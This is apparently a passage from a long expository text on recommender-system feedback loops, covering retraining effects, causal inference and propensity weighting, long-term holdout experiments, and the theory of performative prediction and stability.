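Platforms routinely retrain on users' choices, but that alone doesn't show that retraining makes much difference, so the second premise needs a different kind of evidence. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a platform that briefly changed its recommendations and then changed them back. The effects lasted for weeks afterwards.

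The platform is one of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 it asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For eight days, it gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It removed the bonus once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so each person was shown at most one clip because of it. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

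Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2% of the controls. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign and then returned to normal, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. As expected, two checks found no effect on people who never opened the app at night or on live-stream viewing, which the boost did not cover.

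Luo and colleagues describe what amounts to exposure bias. They believe the system had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system updated its recommendations.

The composition of people's feeds supports this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the controls', and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. In general, a category gained more if it had already been common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Luo and colleagues also found that treated users became slightly more likely to watch almost everything the system offered them, with no significant link to celebrities. If the clips had simply worked as advertising for celebrities, the increase should have been especially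 large for celebrity-related videos.

The study's weakness is that the platform randomised the boost but not the retraining. A direct test would need another group that saw the same clips but whose responses the platform left out of the training data. Without one, the study cannot rule out that some of the after-effect came from users getting into the habit of staying up later. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across 38 categories. But the system also uses the time of day to score videos, so someone awake at 3 a.m. may get a different mix even if the model has learned nothing new about them. Treated users were on the app late at night more often throughout the eight weeks.

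The theory predicts the largest change among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but they offer only weak support for the theory because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Parts of the model also learn from all users together, so the campaign may have changed the control group's recommendations too, which would make the measured effect too small.

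If Luo and colleagues are right, retraining made the recommendations more accurate by correcting the system's underestimate of an interest. People watched more of what the system recommended, but they slept less, although the campaign was supposed to help them sleep more. The study did not measure their wellbeing, so it does not show whether they were better off. But a standard test that ended with the campaign would have missed the following eight weeks.

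### Simulations of repeated retraining

Nobody has published a randomised experiment that follows a retrained recommender for years, so researchers use simulations and mathematical models to study long-term effects. Chaney and colleagues (2018) simulated recommenders that learned from choices they had already influenced, and found that users became more alike without getting more of what they valued. Jiang and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically how a user's interests and a system's suggestions can push each other towards extremes. Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) modelled how a recommender can amplify a user's existing preferences.

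*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulation on five years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. In the simulation, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly, mostly because of people who bought a moderate amount or a lot, but overall demand became concentrated on fewer categories. Both can happen at once if the system introduces everyone to the same new categories. Whether customers also became more similar to each other depended on the algorithm.

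The same group, Barlacchi and colleagues, re-examined the result in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. They found that the increase in individual diversity came from the way researchers had made the comparison. Researchers had compared the final results of simulations run with different adoption rates, and people who followed recommendations more often ended up with more varied consumption. But when they fixed the adoption rate and tracked diversity over time, individual diversity fell under every algorithm in both datasets.

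An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose diversity falls from 50 to 40 for people who rarely follow recommendations, and from 70 to 55 for people who often do. Comparing the final scores, 55 and 40, makes the recommender look good for diversity, even though diversity fell in both groups.

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) note in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* that simulations often find individual diversity rising while collective diversity falls, but that a randomised experiment with real users on Spotify found the reverse.

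### Restaurants in four cities

Weng and colleagues applied the same approach to places to eat, where one person's choice affects others because room is limited and customers share a space. They simulated 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago, using records of real people's movements from 2016 and 2017. The simulation kept people's real schedules and changed only where they ate. For each meal, the system suggested up to 20 places within reach and not yet full. It retrained every week on the last four months of visits, and the simulation covered about three years. In a comparison version, the system trained once and never updated.

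In every city and under every algorithm, at least a fifth of the venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents. The figure ranged from 21% to 71% with weekly retraining, and from 5% to 30% without it. Weng and colleagues define retraining's share of the loss as

(unvisited with retraining − unvisited without it) / unvisited with retraining,

which came to between 55% and 75%. The mechanism is simple. A venue that gets no visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the system stops recommending it, and it gets no visits after that. The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. Lower-income neighbourhoods also lost more, but income had a much weaker association with the losses than activity did.

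The other outcome was income segregation. The researchers divided people into four equal income groups, using the average income of their home neighbourhood, and calculated what share of each resident's company at restaurants came from each group. If τ₁ to τ₄ are these shares, the resident's segregation is

S = ⅔ × (|τ₁ − ¼| + |τ₂ − ¼| + |τ₃ − ¼| + |τ₄ − ¼|).

This measure is 0 if all four groups are equally represented and 1 if the resident meets only one of them. In the Boston results below, accuracy measures how well the algorithm predicted people's real visits before the loop began.

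| What the algorithm recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues with no visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the resident already visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places similar to those the resident visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places people usually go next from a similar location | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |
| No recommender (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

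The most accurate algorithm produced the most segregation in all four cities, between 15% and 21% more than in people's real visits. It predicts well because people tend to return to the same places, and it sends them back there. The bottom two algorithms in the table reduced segregation by sending everyone to the same restaurants. Retraining accounted for about three quarters of the extra segregation under the most accurate algorithm and reduced segregation further under the bottom two.

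A platform that picked its algorithm by accuracy would therefore choose the most segregating one. The second algorithm is only 4% to 5% less accurate and does better on both of the other measures in every city.

Weng and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, which adds a bonus for less popular venues to the algorithm's own score:

new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus.

The bonus shrinks as more residents visit the venue, and λ sets its weight. In single runs for Boston that lost no more than 15% of accuracy, the number of unvisited venues fell by between 54% and 75%. Segregation fell by between 4% and 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. Like the random noise in Knight's model of taste, this remedy requires no model of how recommendations influence people, because the platform only has to count visitors. But the remedy would fail a test of accuracy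 on past data, since such a test measures the lost accuracy and none of the benefit.

### How much follows from the assumptions

The main results in the four-city study assume that residents always follow the recommendations, and the size of the venue losses depends heavily on this assumption. A resident who ignored the system would go to the restaurant they visited in real life, and those real visits cover more than 95% of the venues over six months. A restaurant that would normally get five visits from the simulated residents in three months loses all five if the system stops recommending it and people always follow the system. If they follow it half the time, the chance of losing all five is one in 32, so at least one resident will probably still visit, which will put the restaurant back in the training data.

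The assumption that people always follow recommendations also contributes to the segregation result. The most accurate algorithm recommends places a resident already knows, so simulated residents who always follow it have little opportunity to try new places, although real people do try them. Weng and colleagues repeated the Boston simulation with residents following between 25% and 75% of recommendations, and the algorithms kept the same order from most to least segregating. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the 15% to 21% figure. An "unvisited" venue has not necessarily closed, because the simulation tracks only a sample of residents and leaves everyone else's visits unchanged.

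In the shopping simulations, people accept recommendations at a fixed rate, however well the suggestions suit them, so purchases broaden almost automatically if the system suggests unfamiliar categories. The 2025 paper's measure of individual diversity also reflects only how evenly people spread their purchases over the categories they have already bought from. Someone who buys equally from two categories gets the same perfect score as someone who buys equally from 50.

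The rule for unaided choice matters even more. When simulated shoppers ignore the recommender, they choose from a shortlist that contains 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often bought before and 20% unfamiliar ones. The appeal of each item on the list is

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise,

where s is the item's popularity, G measures how unevenly the shopper's past purchases are spread, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The term c is the shopper's average number of purchases. It is the same for every item, so it has no effect on which one they choose. Nothing in the formula represents a liking for a particular product. Personal history matters only through the shortlist and through G, and a higher G makes popular items more attractive. Shoppers whose purchases become concentrated will therefore lean further towards popular items even when they ignore the recommender.

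The shoppers' own rule could explain part of the decline in individual diversity over time. Barlacchi and colleagues found that how often people followed recommendations mainly affected how diverse their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on how it changed afterwards. If recommendations were driving the decline, we would expect a steeper decline among people who follow them more often. Comparing these results with a simulation in which nobody follows recommendations would show how much of the decline the shoppers' own rule produces.

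## Separating what people want from what the recommendation did

A researcher can rerun a simulation with nobody following the recommendations and compare the results, but a platform only has data on what people did while its recommender was running. It has to use that data to estimate what they would have done without the recommender. Measuring the recommender's influence and correcting for it are therefore problems of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone.

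Suppose most people who see album A play it. The recommendation may have persuaded them, or the system may be showing A to people who already like it. Statisticians write the share observed in the log as P(play | shown), and the share who would play A if the system showed it to people regardless of their tastes as P(play | do(shown)). The two differ whenever the system chooses whom to show A based on their tastes, as personalised systems are designed to do. The share who would play A without any recommendation is a third quantity, P(play | do(nothing shown)), and a log contains no direct observations of it if the system always recommended something.

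### Why a system's own choices are not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "delusion" for the error a model makes when it treats its own actions as observations. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained on the choices of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so it learns that the opened box contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It picks one at random and, applying what it learned, assigns probability one to the prize being in that box, although the correct probability is still one half.

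The same mistake can persist despite bad results. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it takes the choice as evidence for machine 3, because the expert would be six times as likely to play that machine if it were the best. The loss is only a third as likely if machine 3 is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that machine 3 is the best, so the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay out. If it ignores its own choice and learns only from the loss, the odds fall to a third of what they were. In the three runs shown for each kind of model, two of the models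 that counted their own choices spent most of 20 rounds on a wrong machine, while all three that ignored them ended up mostly playing the best one.

A recommender that trains on play counts without recording which plays it prompted treats its own influence as evidence of what people want. A language model retrained on web text it wrote makes the same mistake, and Ortega and colleagues say this will only confirm its biases. They recommend treating the system's past outputs as interventions and learning only from their effects. This makes a large difference when the other evidence is ambiguous but little when it is very informative.

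This rule doesn't show what people would choose without a recommendation. A system that follows it will estimate how often people play A when it recommends A, but correcting for the recommendation's influence also requires data on what they do when it recommends something else, or nothing.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

Such comparisons can be misleading when they rely on existing logs. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) examined 4,000 result pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the system had predicted a high chance of a click on the first, and on 6.2% of pages where it had predicted a low one. These figures alone suggest that a popular ad helps the one below it. But when the researchers also separated pages by whether the second ad's own predicted chance of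 a click was high or low, users in both groups clicked it less often when the first ad's predicted chance was high. The overall pattern probably arose because people searching for something to buy click more ads of every kind. Accounting for some other cause that nobody recorded might reverse the result again.

Randomisation solves this problem, because a random choice has no connection with anyone's intentions. It need not be an even split. Suppose that a system chooses between A and B at random over 1,000 visits, showing A 90% of the time. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the chance that the system would show the item, which is its propensity:

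| Option | Times shown | Clicks | Chance of being shown | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 / 0.9 = 100 |
| B | 100 | 15 | 0.1 | 15 / 0.1 = 150 |

In the raw counts, A received six times as many clicks as B. The weighted counts estimate how many clicks each option would have received if the system had shown it on all 1,000 visits, and B is ahead in those.

In a personalised system, the chance of being shown an item differs from person to person. If the system shows B to jazz fans half the time and to everyone else 2% of the time, a jazz fan's click on B counts as two clicks and anyone else's counts as 50. The operator therefore has to record the chance along with each recommendation.

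This method produces noisy estimates. If people really click on B 15% of the time, chance alone will typically move the number of clicks in 100 showings by three or four in either direction. Weighting multiplies that error by ten, so the estimate of 150 has a standard error of about 36, compared with 10 for A. Chance could therefore easily produce B's lead of 50 clicks. At these click rates, the operator would need about 2,100 visits to establish the difference at the usual 95% level, or nearly 20,000 if the system showed B only 1% of the time.

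One remedy is to discard observations with very large weights. Bottou and colleagues set the cut-off at the fifth-largest weight in their data. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves out some of the clicks it is supposed to count, so they also calculate how much error the omission could cause. They report this uncertainty separately from ordinary sampling error because more of the same data will reduce sampling error, but only a different experiment, which shows the rare options more often, will fill in the missing cases.

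Weighting corrects for exposure bias, which arises here because the system rarely showed B, but it doesn't remove the influence of the recommendation itself. The figure of 150 describes people the system shows B to. If B gains more from being recommended than A does, as one option did in a version of the A/B example, the weighted counts will still favour B. To estimate what people would choose unaided, the system must show neither option on some randomly chosen occasions and record what people pick.

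### Experiments at Bing and Netflix

Bottou and colleagues tested the approach on the minimum score an ad needs to appear in the prominent position above Bing's search results. For five weeks they multiplied this threshold by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between about 0.5 and 1.7. They reweighted the data from 22 million result pages to estimate how other thresholds would have affected the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue. As a check, they lowered the threshold by about 18% for a separate set of pages, and the results closely matched their estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

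The researchers can also use the same data to answer questions they hadn't thought of when they collected it, such as whether to set different thresholds for different searches. But the estimates quickly became less certain for thresholds outside the range tested in the experiment.

These estimates also exclude any change in the people using Bing. The researchers randomised each page separately, so someone might see few ads on one search and many on the next. Because everyone sees a mixture, the design can measure whether an extra ad gets a click today, but not whether people shown too many ads learn to ignore them. Bottou and colleagues explicitly ask how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they advise operators to track separate signs of satisfaction in case that assumption fails.

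A recent study at Netflix tries to separate taste from influence directly. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, model the appeal of a title to a viewer as

appeal = match with the viewer's tastes + bonus if recommended + noise.

The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the home page displays it. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, who chose from about 7,000 titles. Netflix's recommender includes some random exploration, so people with similar histories don't always see the same titles, and the researchers can use this variation to estimate the bonus.

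The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The correlation between where the model predicted viewing would move and where it actually moved was 0.86.

The model can then break down a difference that a log would show only as a total. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of that gap to selection, because the first group would have been more likely to watch anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, the extra effect of recommending the title to people it suits. Crediting the whole gap to the recommendation would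 therefore overstate its influence by about a factor of two. Still, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, and replacing the system with random recommendations would reduce engagement by an estimated 16%.

Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and they avoid claims about whether viewers are better off. Their model gives a recommended title the same bonus for every user, so it can't identify people who are unusually easy to persuade. It does separate the effect of a current recommendation from a viewer's current tastes. More importantly for correcting a recommender's influence, though, it infers those tastes from what the viewer has watched, which earlier recommendations influenced.

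### Looking for the system's own fingerprints

Both of these studies start from a known recommendation or setting and ask what it does. In a large system, where many models use one another's outputs, engineers may not know where to look. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine that tries to identify news. It has learned that news results get many clicks, so it features results that it predicts are news. Featuring them brings more clicks, which makes them look even more like news. Their test detects such a loop without anyone having to know its route:

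1. Compute today's prediction for each item and record it.
2. Draw a small random number for each item, record that too, and let the live system use the sum of the two.
3. Wait for the next round of predictions, and fit a curve that predicts them from the original predictions in step 1. Subtract the curve, which removes the part of the new prediction that the old one would lead us to expect anyway.
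4. Check whether the remainder varies with the random numbers from step 2.

The random numbers have no connection with the items except through what the system did with them. If they leave a trace in the next round, the system is influencing its own data. In the simplest case the trace is a straight line with slope

β = covariance(next prediction, random number) / variance(random number).

If adding 0.1 to a prediction tends to raise the next one by 0.03, β is 0.3. The standard error of β is roughly the natural variation in the predictions divided by the size of the added noise and by the square root of the number of items. With natural variation of 0.5, added noise of 0.1 and 100,000 items, the standard error is about 0.016, so a β of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Noise a tenth as large would disturb the service less, but the standard error would rise to 0.16, and a β of 0.3 would be hard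 to distinguish from chance.

Wager and colleagues tried the test on a classifier from a working search engine, which engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 historical records, used half to fit the model, and simulated feedback in the other half over five periods. The simulation used half a dozen rules, such as increasing a feature's value after a positive prediction, which the researchers chose to break the test's assumption that feedback depends only on the previous prediction. The test still recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump that the researchers had set the test up to look for, though the fit wasn't perfect. Because the feedback was simulated, this shows that the method can work at a realistic scale, but not that the search engine had a feedback loop.

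The test also can't estimate the overall level of feedback, only how feedback varies between predictions. Suppose that using any prediction, high or low, raises the next one by 0.2. The random numbers don't change this effect, so the test doesn't detect it. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, "rather arbitrarily" in their words.

### When more data does not help

Without any randomness, the problem can be impossible to solve. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank's prediction is a fixed function of the application, identical applications always get the same prediction, and the bank never sees how an applicant would fare with a different one. It could attribute the defaults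 entirely to what is in the applications or partly to the interest rates, and both explanations would fit its records equally well. The paper proves that no amount of such data can settle the question. The operator of a feed has the same problem if the feed scores posts by a fixed rule and always shows the highest-scoring ones.

Random variation in the predictions solves the problem, but only for predictions that had some chance of occurring. The paper identifies two other methods. If the applications affect defaults in a simple way, such as a straight line, while the bank's model is a complicated curve, then any matching curve in the defaults must come from the predictions. And if the bank sorts people into categories, researchers can compare applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it, who are otherwise alike. In a feed, they can similarly compare posts that narrowly made the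 first screen with posts that narrowly missed it. Both methods assume that the effect of the prediction simply adds to the effect of everything else. If it doesn't, the comparison at the cut-off shows the prediction's effect only for cases near the cut-off.

All of these methods require the operator to have recorded its predictions. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), also advises recording them and treats identification as an important practical obstacle. But having the recorded predictions isn't sufficient. In simulations based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added the old system's predictions to a model meant to forecast outcomes under a new system, and the forecasts got worse when none of their conditions held. They advise operators to use such models for small changes to a system and to explore gradually.

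### Control groups that share data or friends

A randomised test normally assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect another. Users break this assumption when they share posts or tell friends about a product, and the recommender breaks it when it trains on everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large platform recommended more recent content to one group. The control group also began consuming more recent content, although its algorithm hadn't changed. The platform had assigned whole countries to each group to limit contact between friends, so the researchers attributed the spillover to shared training data. Luo and colleagues thought shared training data might have diluted the effect they measured, too.

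Li and colleagues prove that sharing data can even make the worse of two algorithms win a test between them. For example, one recommender might always show whatever has done best so far, while another sometimes tries alternatives. On its own, the first may get stuck showing A even though people prefer B. When the two share data, the second tries B and the first learns from the results without having to experiment. The first then shows B to all of its users while the second is still experimenting on some of its own, so the first wins the test. The platform adopts it for everyone, and with no other recommender trying alternatives, it can get stuck again. If the worse algorithm's fault is that it explores too much, sharing data doesn't reverse the result.

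Such a test is therefore biased against recommenders that collect the varied data needed to measure influence. Li and colleagues suggest a check that platforms can make during the usual staged rollout of a new algorithm. If performance across all users falls as the apparent winner serves more of them, the test result was probably wrong.

Platforms can also separate the groups. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) compares three designs: assigning clusters of users together, training each algorithm only on its own group's data, and dividing both users and items between the groups. But separation leaves each algorithm with less data to learn from, and the company may have to train and store two versions of every model involved, which becomes impractical when it runs many tests at once.

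### Slow effects

To detect slow effects, a platform needs a holdout group, a random set of users from whom it withholds a change for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for longer.

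Most of the experts thought that short tests usually get the direction right. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. That is good evidence about business decisions, but two months is a short time for tastes to change, and such companies mostly track visits and revenue. Systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce. In a long advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

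The most relevant of the known reversals include several that followed changes to content quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its penalties for low quality, including those against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the holdout group's by three months. A recommender that learned from the first few weeks of either experiment would have treated the worse content as what people wanted.

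Platforms try to avoid the wait by predicting long-term results from short-term ones. Past experiments are a better basis for these predictions than ordinary user records, in which short-term and long-term activity can be linked because some people have more free time, whatever the platform does. At Pandora, methods based on ordinary records sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Past experiments can also mislead. If people who were active on day seven of earlier tests tended to stay, a team could send everyone a notification on day seven, which would raise activity that day without making anyone more likely to stay.

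Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. But a recommender that learns retrains throughout the experiment, so after two years the researchers are measuring the effect of a long series of systems. Freezing the recommender would make the treatment easier to define but less like the product people use.

Holdout experiments can also make a service worse for the users in the holdout group. In Facebook's experiment, some users got more clickbait for two years so that the company could measure the effect of its penalties. Bing once deliberately made its search results worse for an experiment, and users worked harder to finish the same tasks and gradually came back less often. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. These are reasons to keep the random part of a recommender small, but small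 amounts of randomness produce noisy estimates, so protecting users from experiments also limits what an operator can learn about its influence on them.

### When nobody is unexposed

People in a new holdout group have already used the recommender, so even a perfectly randomised test measures their tastes as they are now, after any influence the recommender has already had. The corrected figure in the A/B example after a year of recommendations has this limitation. Switching the recommender off has it too, as the experiment on X suggested when people's opinions did not change after they left the algorithmic feed.

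New users are a better comparison, but they have used other platforms, they have friends who use this one, and they see posts by people who have learned what ranks well. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's predictions and those it would have made if it had never released any. Their test can't recover those counterfactual predictions, and no other test can observe them directly once a system has reached everyone.

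An operator can preserve part of the comparison between people's choices with and without recommendations by recording choices before launch and withholding the system from a random group from the first day. An operator that did neither can still measure the effects of future changes to its recommendations. But it has no baseline for measuring how much it has already influenced people, and choosing a substitute is partly a moral decision.

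## Forecasts that change their own outcomes

An operator needs a baseline to estimate what people would have chosen without a recommender, and it may no longer have one. A system that anticipates its influence doesn't need that baseline, because it predicts what people will do after it makes its recommendation. But its prediction helps cause the result. A feed that gives a video a high score shows it to more people, so more people watch it, and the score seems justified. It is unclear what accuracy means for such a score.

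Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can influence people and still come true. Suppose forecasting a vote share of p for a candidate leads to an actual share of g(p). If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote, the graph of g has no breaks between forecasts of 0% and 100%, so it must meet the line where forecast and result are equal. The forecast at that point, called a fixed point, comes true even though voters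 have read it.

There may be several fixed points, and some are more harmful than others. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes an older paper on election forecasts, which notes that at least one fixed point leaves the winner the same as if no forecast had been published. Others may come true but change who wins.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on forecasts that change their own outcomes. Like van Amsterdam and colleagues, it uses hospital examples to illustrate both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. A forecast of death can come true because doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and a forecast of readmission can prove false because staff arrange follow-up care.

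### The distribution map

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a machine learning theory of the problem in *Performative Prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances that perform an action, such as apologising by saying "I apologise".

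The theory describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Its central concept is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every θ. In this theory, D can change with θ, because a bank that deploys a stricter credit model gets different applicants and different defaults, and a feed that ranks items differently gets different clicks.

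A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because changing the model changes both the data and how well the model fits a given set of data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data from D(θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model.

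An operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to confirm because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the operator would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast and partly on a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. When X = 1,

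forecast chance of heads = ½ + θ

actual chance of heads = ½ + μ + εθ.

Here μ is the coin's bias regardless of the forecast, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. When X = −1, all the terms after the ½ change sign, so the results are a mirror image. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a forecast of 50% leaves the coin with a 70% chance of heads, and every ten points added to the forecast add two points to that chance.

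| Approach | θ | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the influence: θ = μ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Someone who studied the coin before anyone announced a forecast would predict a 70% chance of heads. Announcing that forecast raises the chance to 74%, so the forecast is four percentage points too low. Retraining on the new tosses gives a forecast of 74% (θ = 0.24), which raises the chance to 74.8%. The next forecast is 74.8% (θ = 0.248), and later ones approach 75% (θ = 0.25). At 75%, the forecast equals the chance of heads, so retraining no longer changes it.

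The stable forecast is honest, but a different forecast has a lower error. If p is the forecast and q the actual chance of heads, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part of the error is the coin's uncertainty, which is greatest when heads and tails are equally likely. The second is the penalty for misstating the odds. Moving the forecast from 75% to 83.3% adds 0.0044 to the second part. But it also makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict, which takes 0.0086 off the first. The lowest-error forecast therefore overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points.

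The three forecasts correspond to three of the ways to account for influence. A correcting system aims at 70%, which is what the figure would be if the forecast had no influence. An anticipating system aims at 75%, and a system that plans for low error chooses 83.3%.

The incentive to misstate the odds grows with the forecast's influence. If ε is 0.29 instead of 0.2, the stable forecast is 78%, but the lowest-error forecast is 98%, even though the coin then comes up heads only 84% of the time. If the influence is self-negating, with an ε of −0.2, the lowest-error forecast is too low, at 64% when the actual chance is 67%, because a higher forecast would push the coin closer to even.

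### When retraining settles down

Retraining reached the stable forecast quickly in the coin example. Perdomo and colleagues prove when this happens in general, using three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between two sets of data is their earth mover's distance, the least effort it takes to reshape one into the other if effort is the amount moved times the distance.
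- The constant γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the data pin the best model down firmly. A loss with a positive γ is strongly convex.
- The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. If β is large, a small change in the data can pull the best model a long way.

Suppose an operator starts from two different models and retrains each on the data it produces. The theorem limits the distance between the retrained models to at most εβ/γ times the distance between the original ones. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one, so every round of retraining brings the models closer. Exactly one stable model then exists, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point.

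In the coin example, only the outcome responds to the forecast, and β and γ are both 2. The threshold is therefore 1, well above the sensitivity of 0.2. Each round should remove four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model, and the gap did shrink from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002.

Retraining may not settle if any of the conditions fails. When ε reaches γ/β, the data may react so strongly that each correction overshoots. If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can fail to settle even when the influence is tiny. In one counterexample, the loss is linear in θ, so the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. Even the slightest response in the data is then enough to make retraining alternate between the two ends forever.

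The theorem also excludes cases where a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in people's behavior. Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a shortcut will be jammed. If the forecast is 50% or more, every driver stays away and the road is clear, but if it is any lower, every driver takes the shortcut and jams it. No forecast is stable, and an app that retrains only on the latest day will alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% and be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues use the same rule, without the traffic setting, as their example of a problem with no stable point.

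Such jumps are common where people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Only students below that level get the help, so the actual chance of graduating jumps there. A feed that shows ten posts has a cut-off too, because a tiny rise in score can move a post from eleventh place, where nobody sees it, to tenth. These jumps may average out over millions of users with different rankings, but they remain for a single user.

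Beyond the threshold, a stable model may exist but be hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. But Farina and Perdomo also prove that an operator can avoid this difficulty by randomising over several models. A learning method has no regret if, over time, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If an operator runs any such method and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the resulting mixture is stable however people respond to the forecasts, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture brings about.

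The traffic app can get this result by training on every day so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0%, the app forecasts 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, and eventually settles at 50%. The road is jammed on about half the days, so the forecasts match the long-run frequency. But they are useless to a driver, even though anyone who knew the rule could predict every jam.

### A stable model can be a poor one

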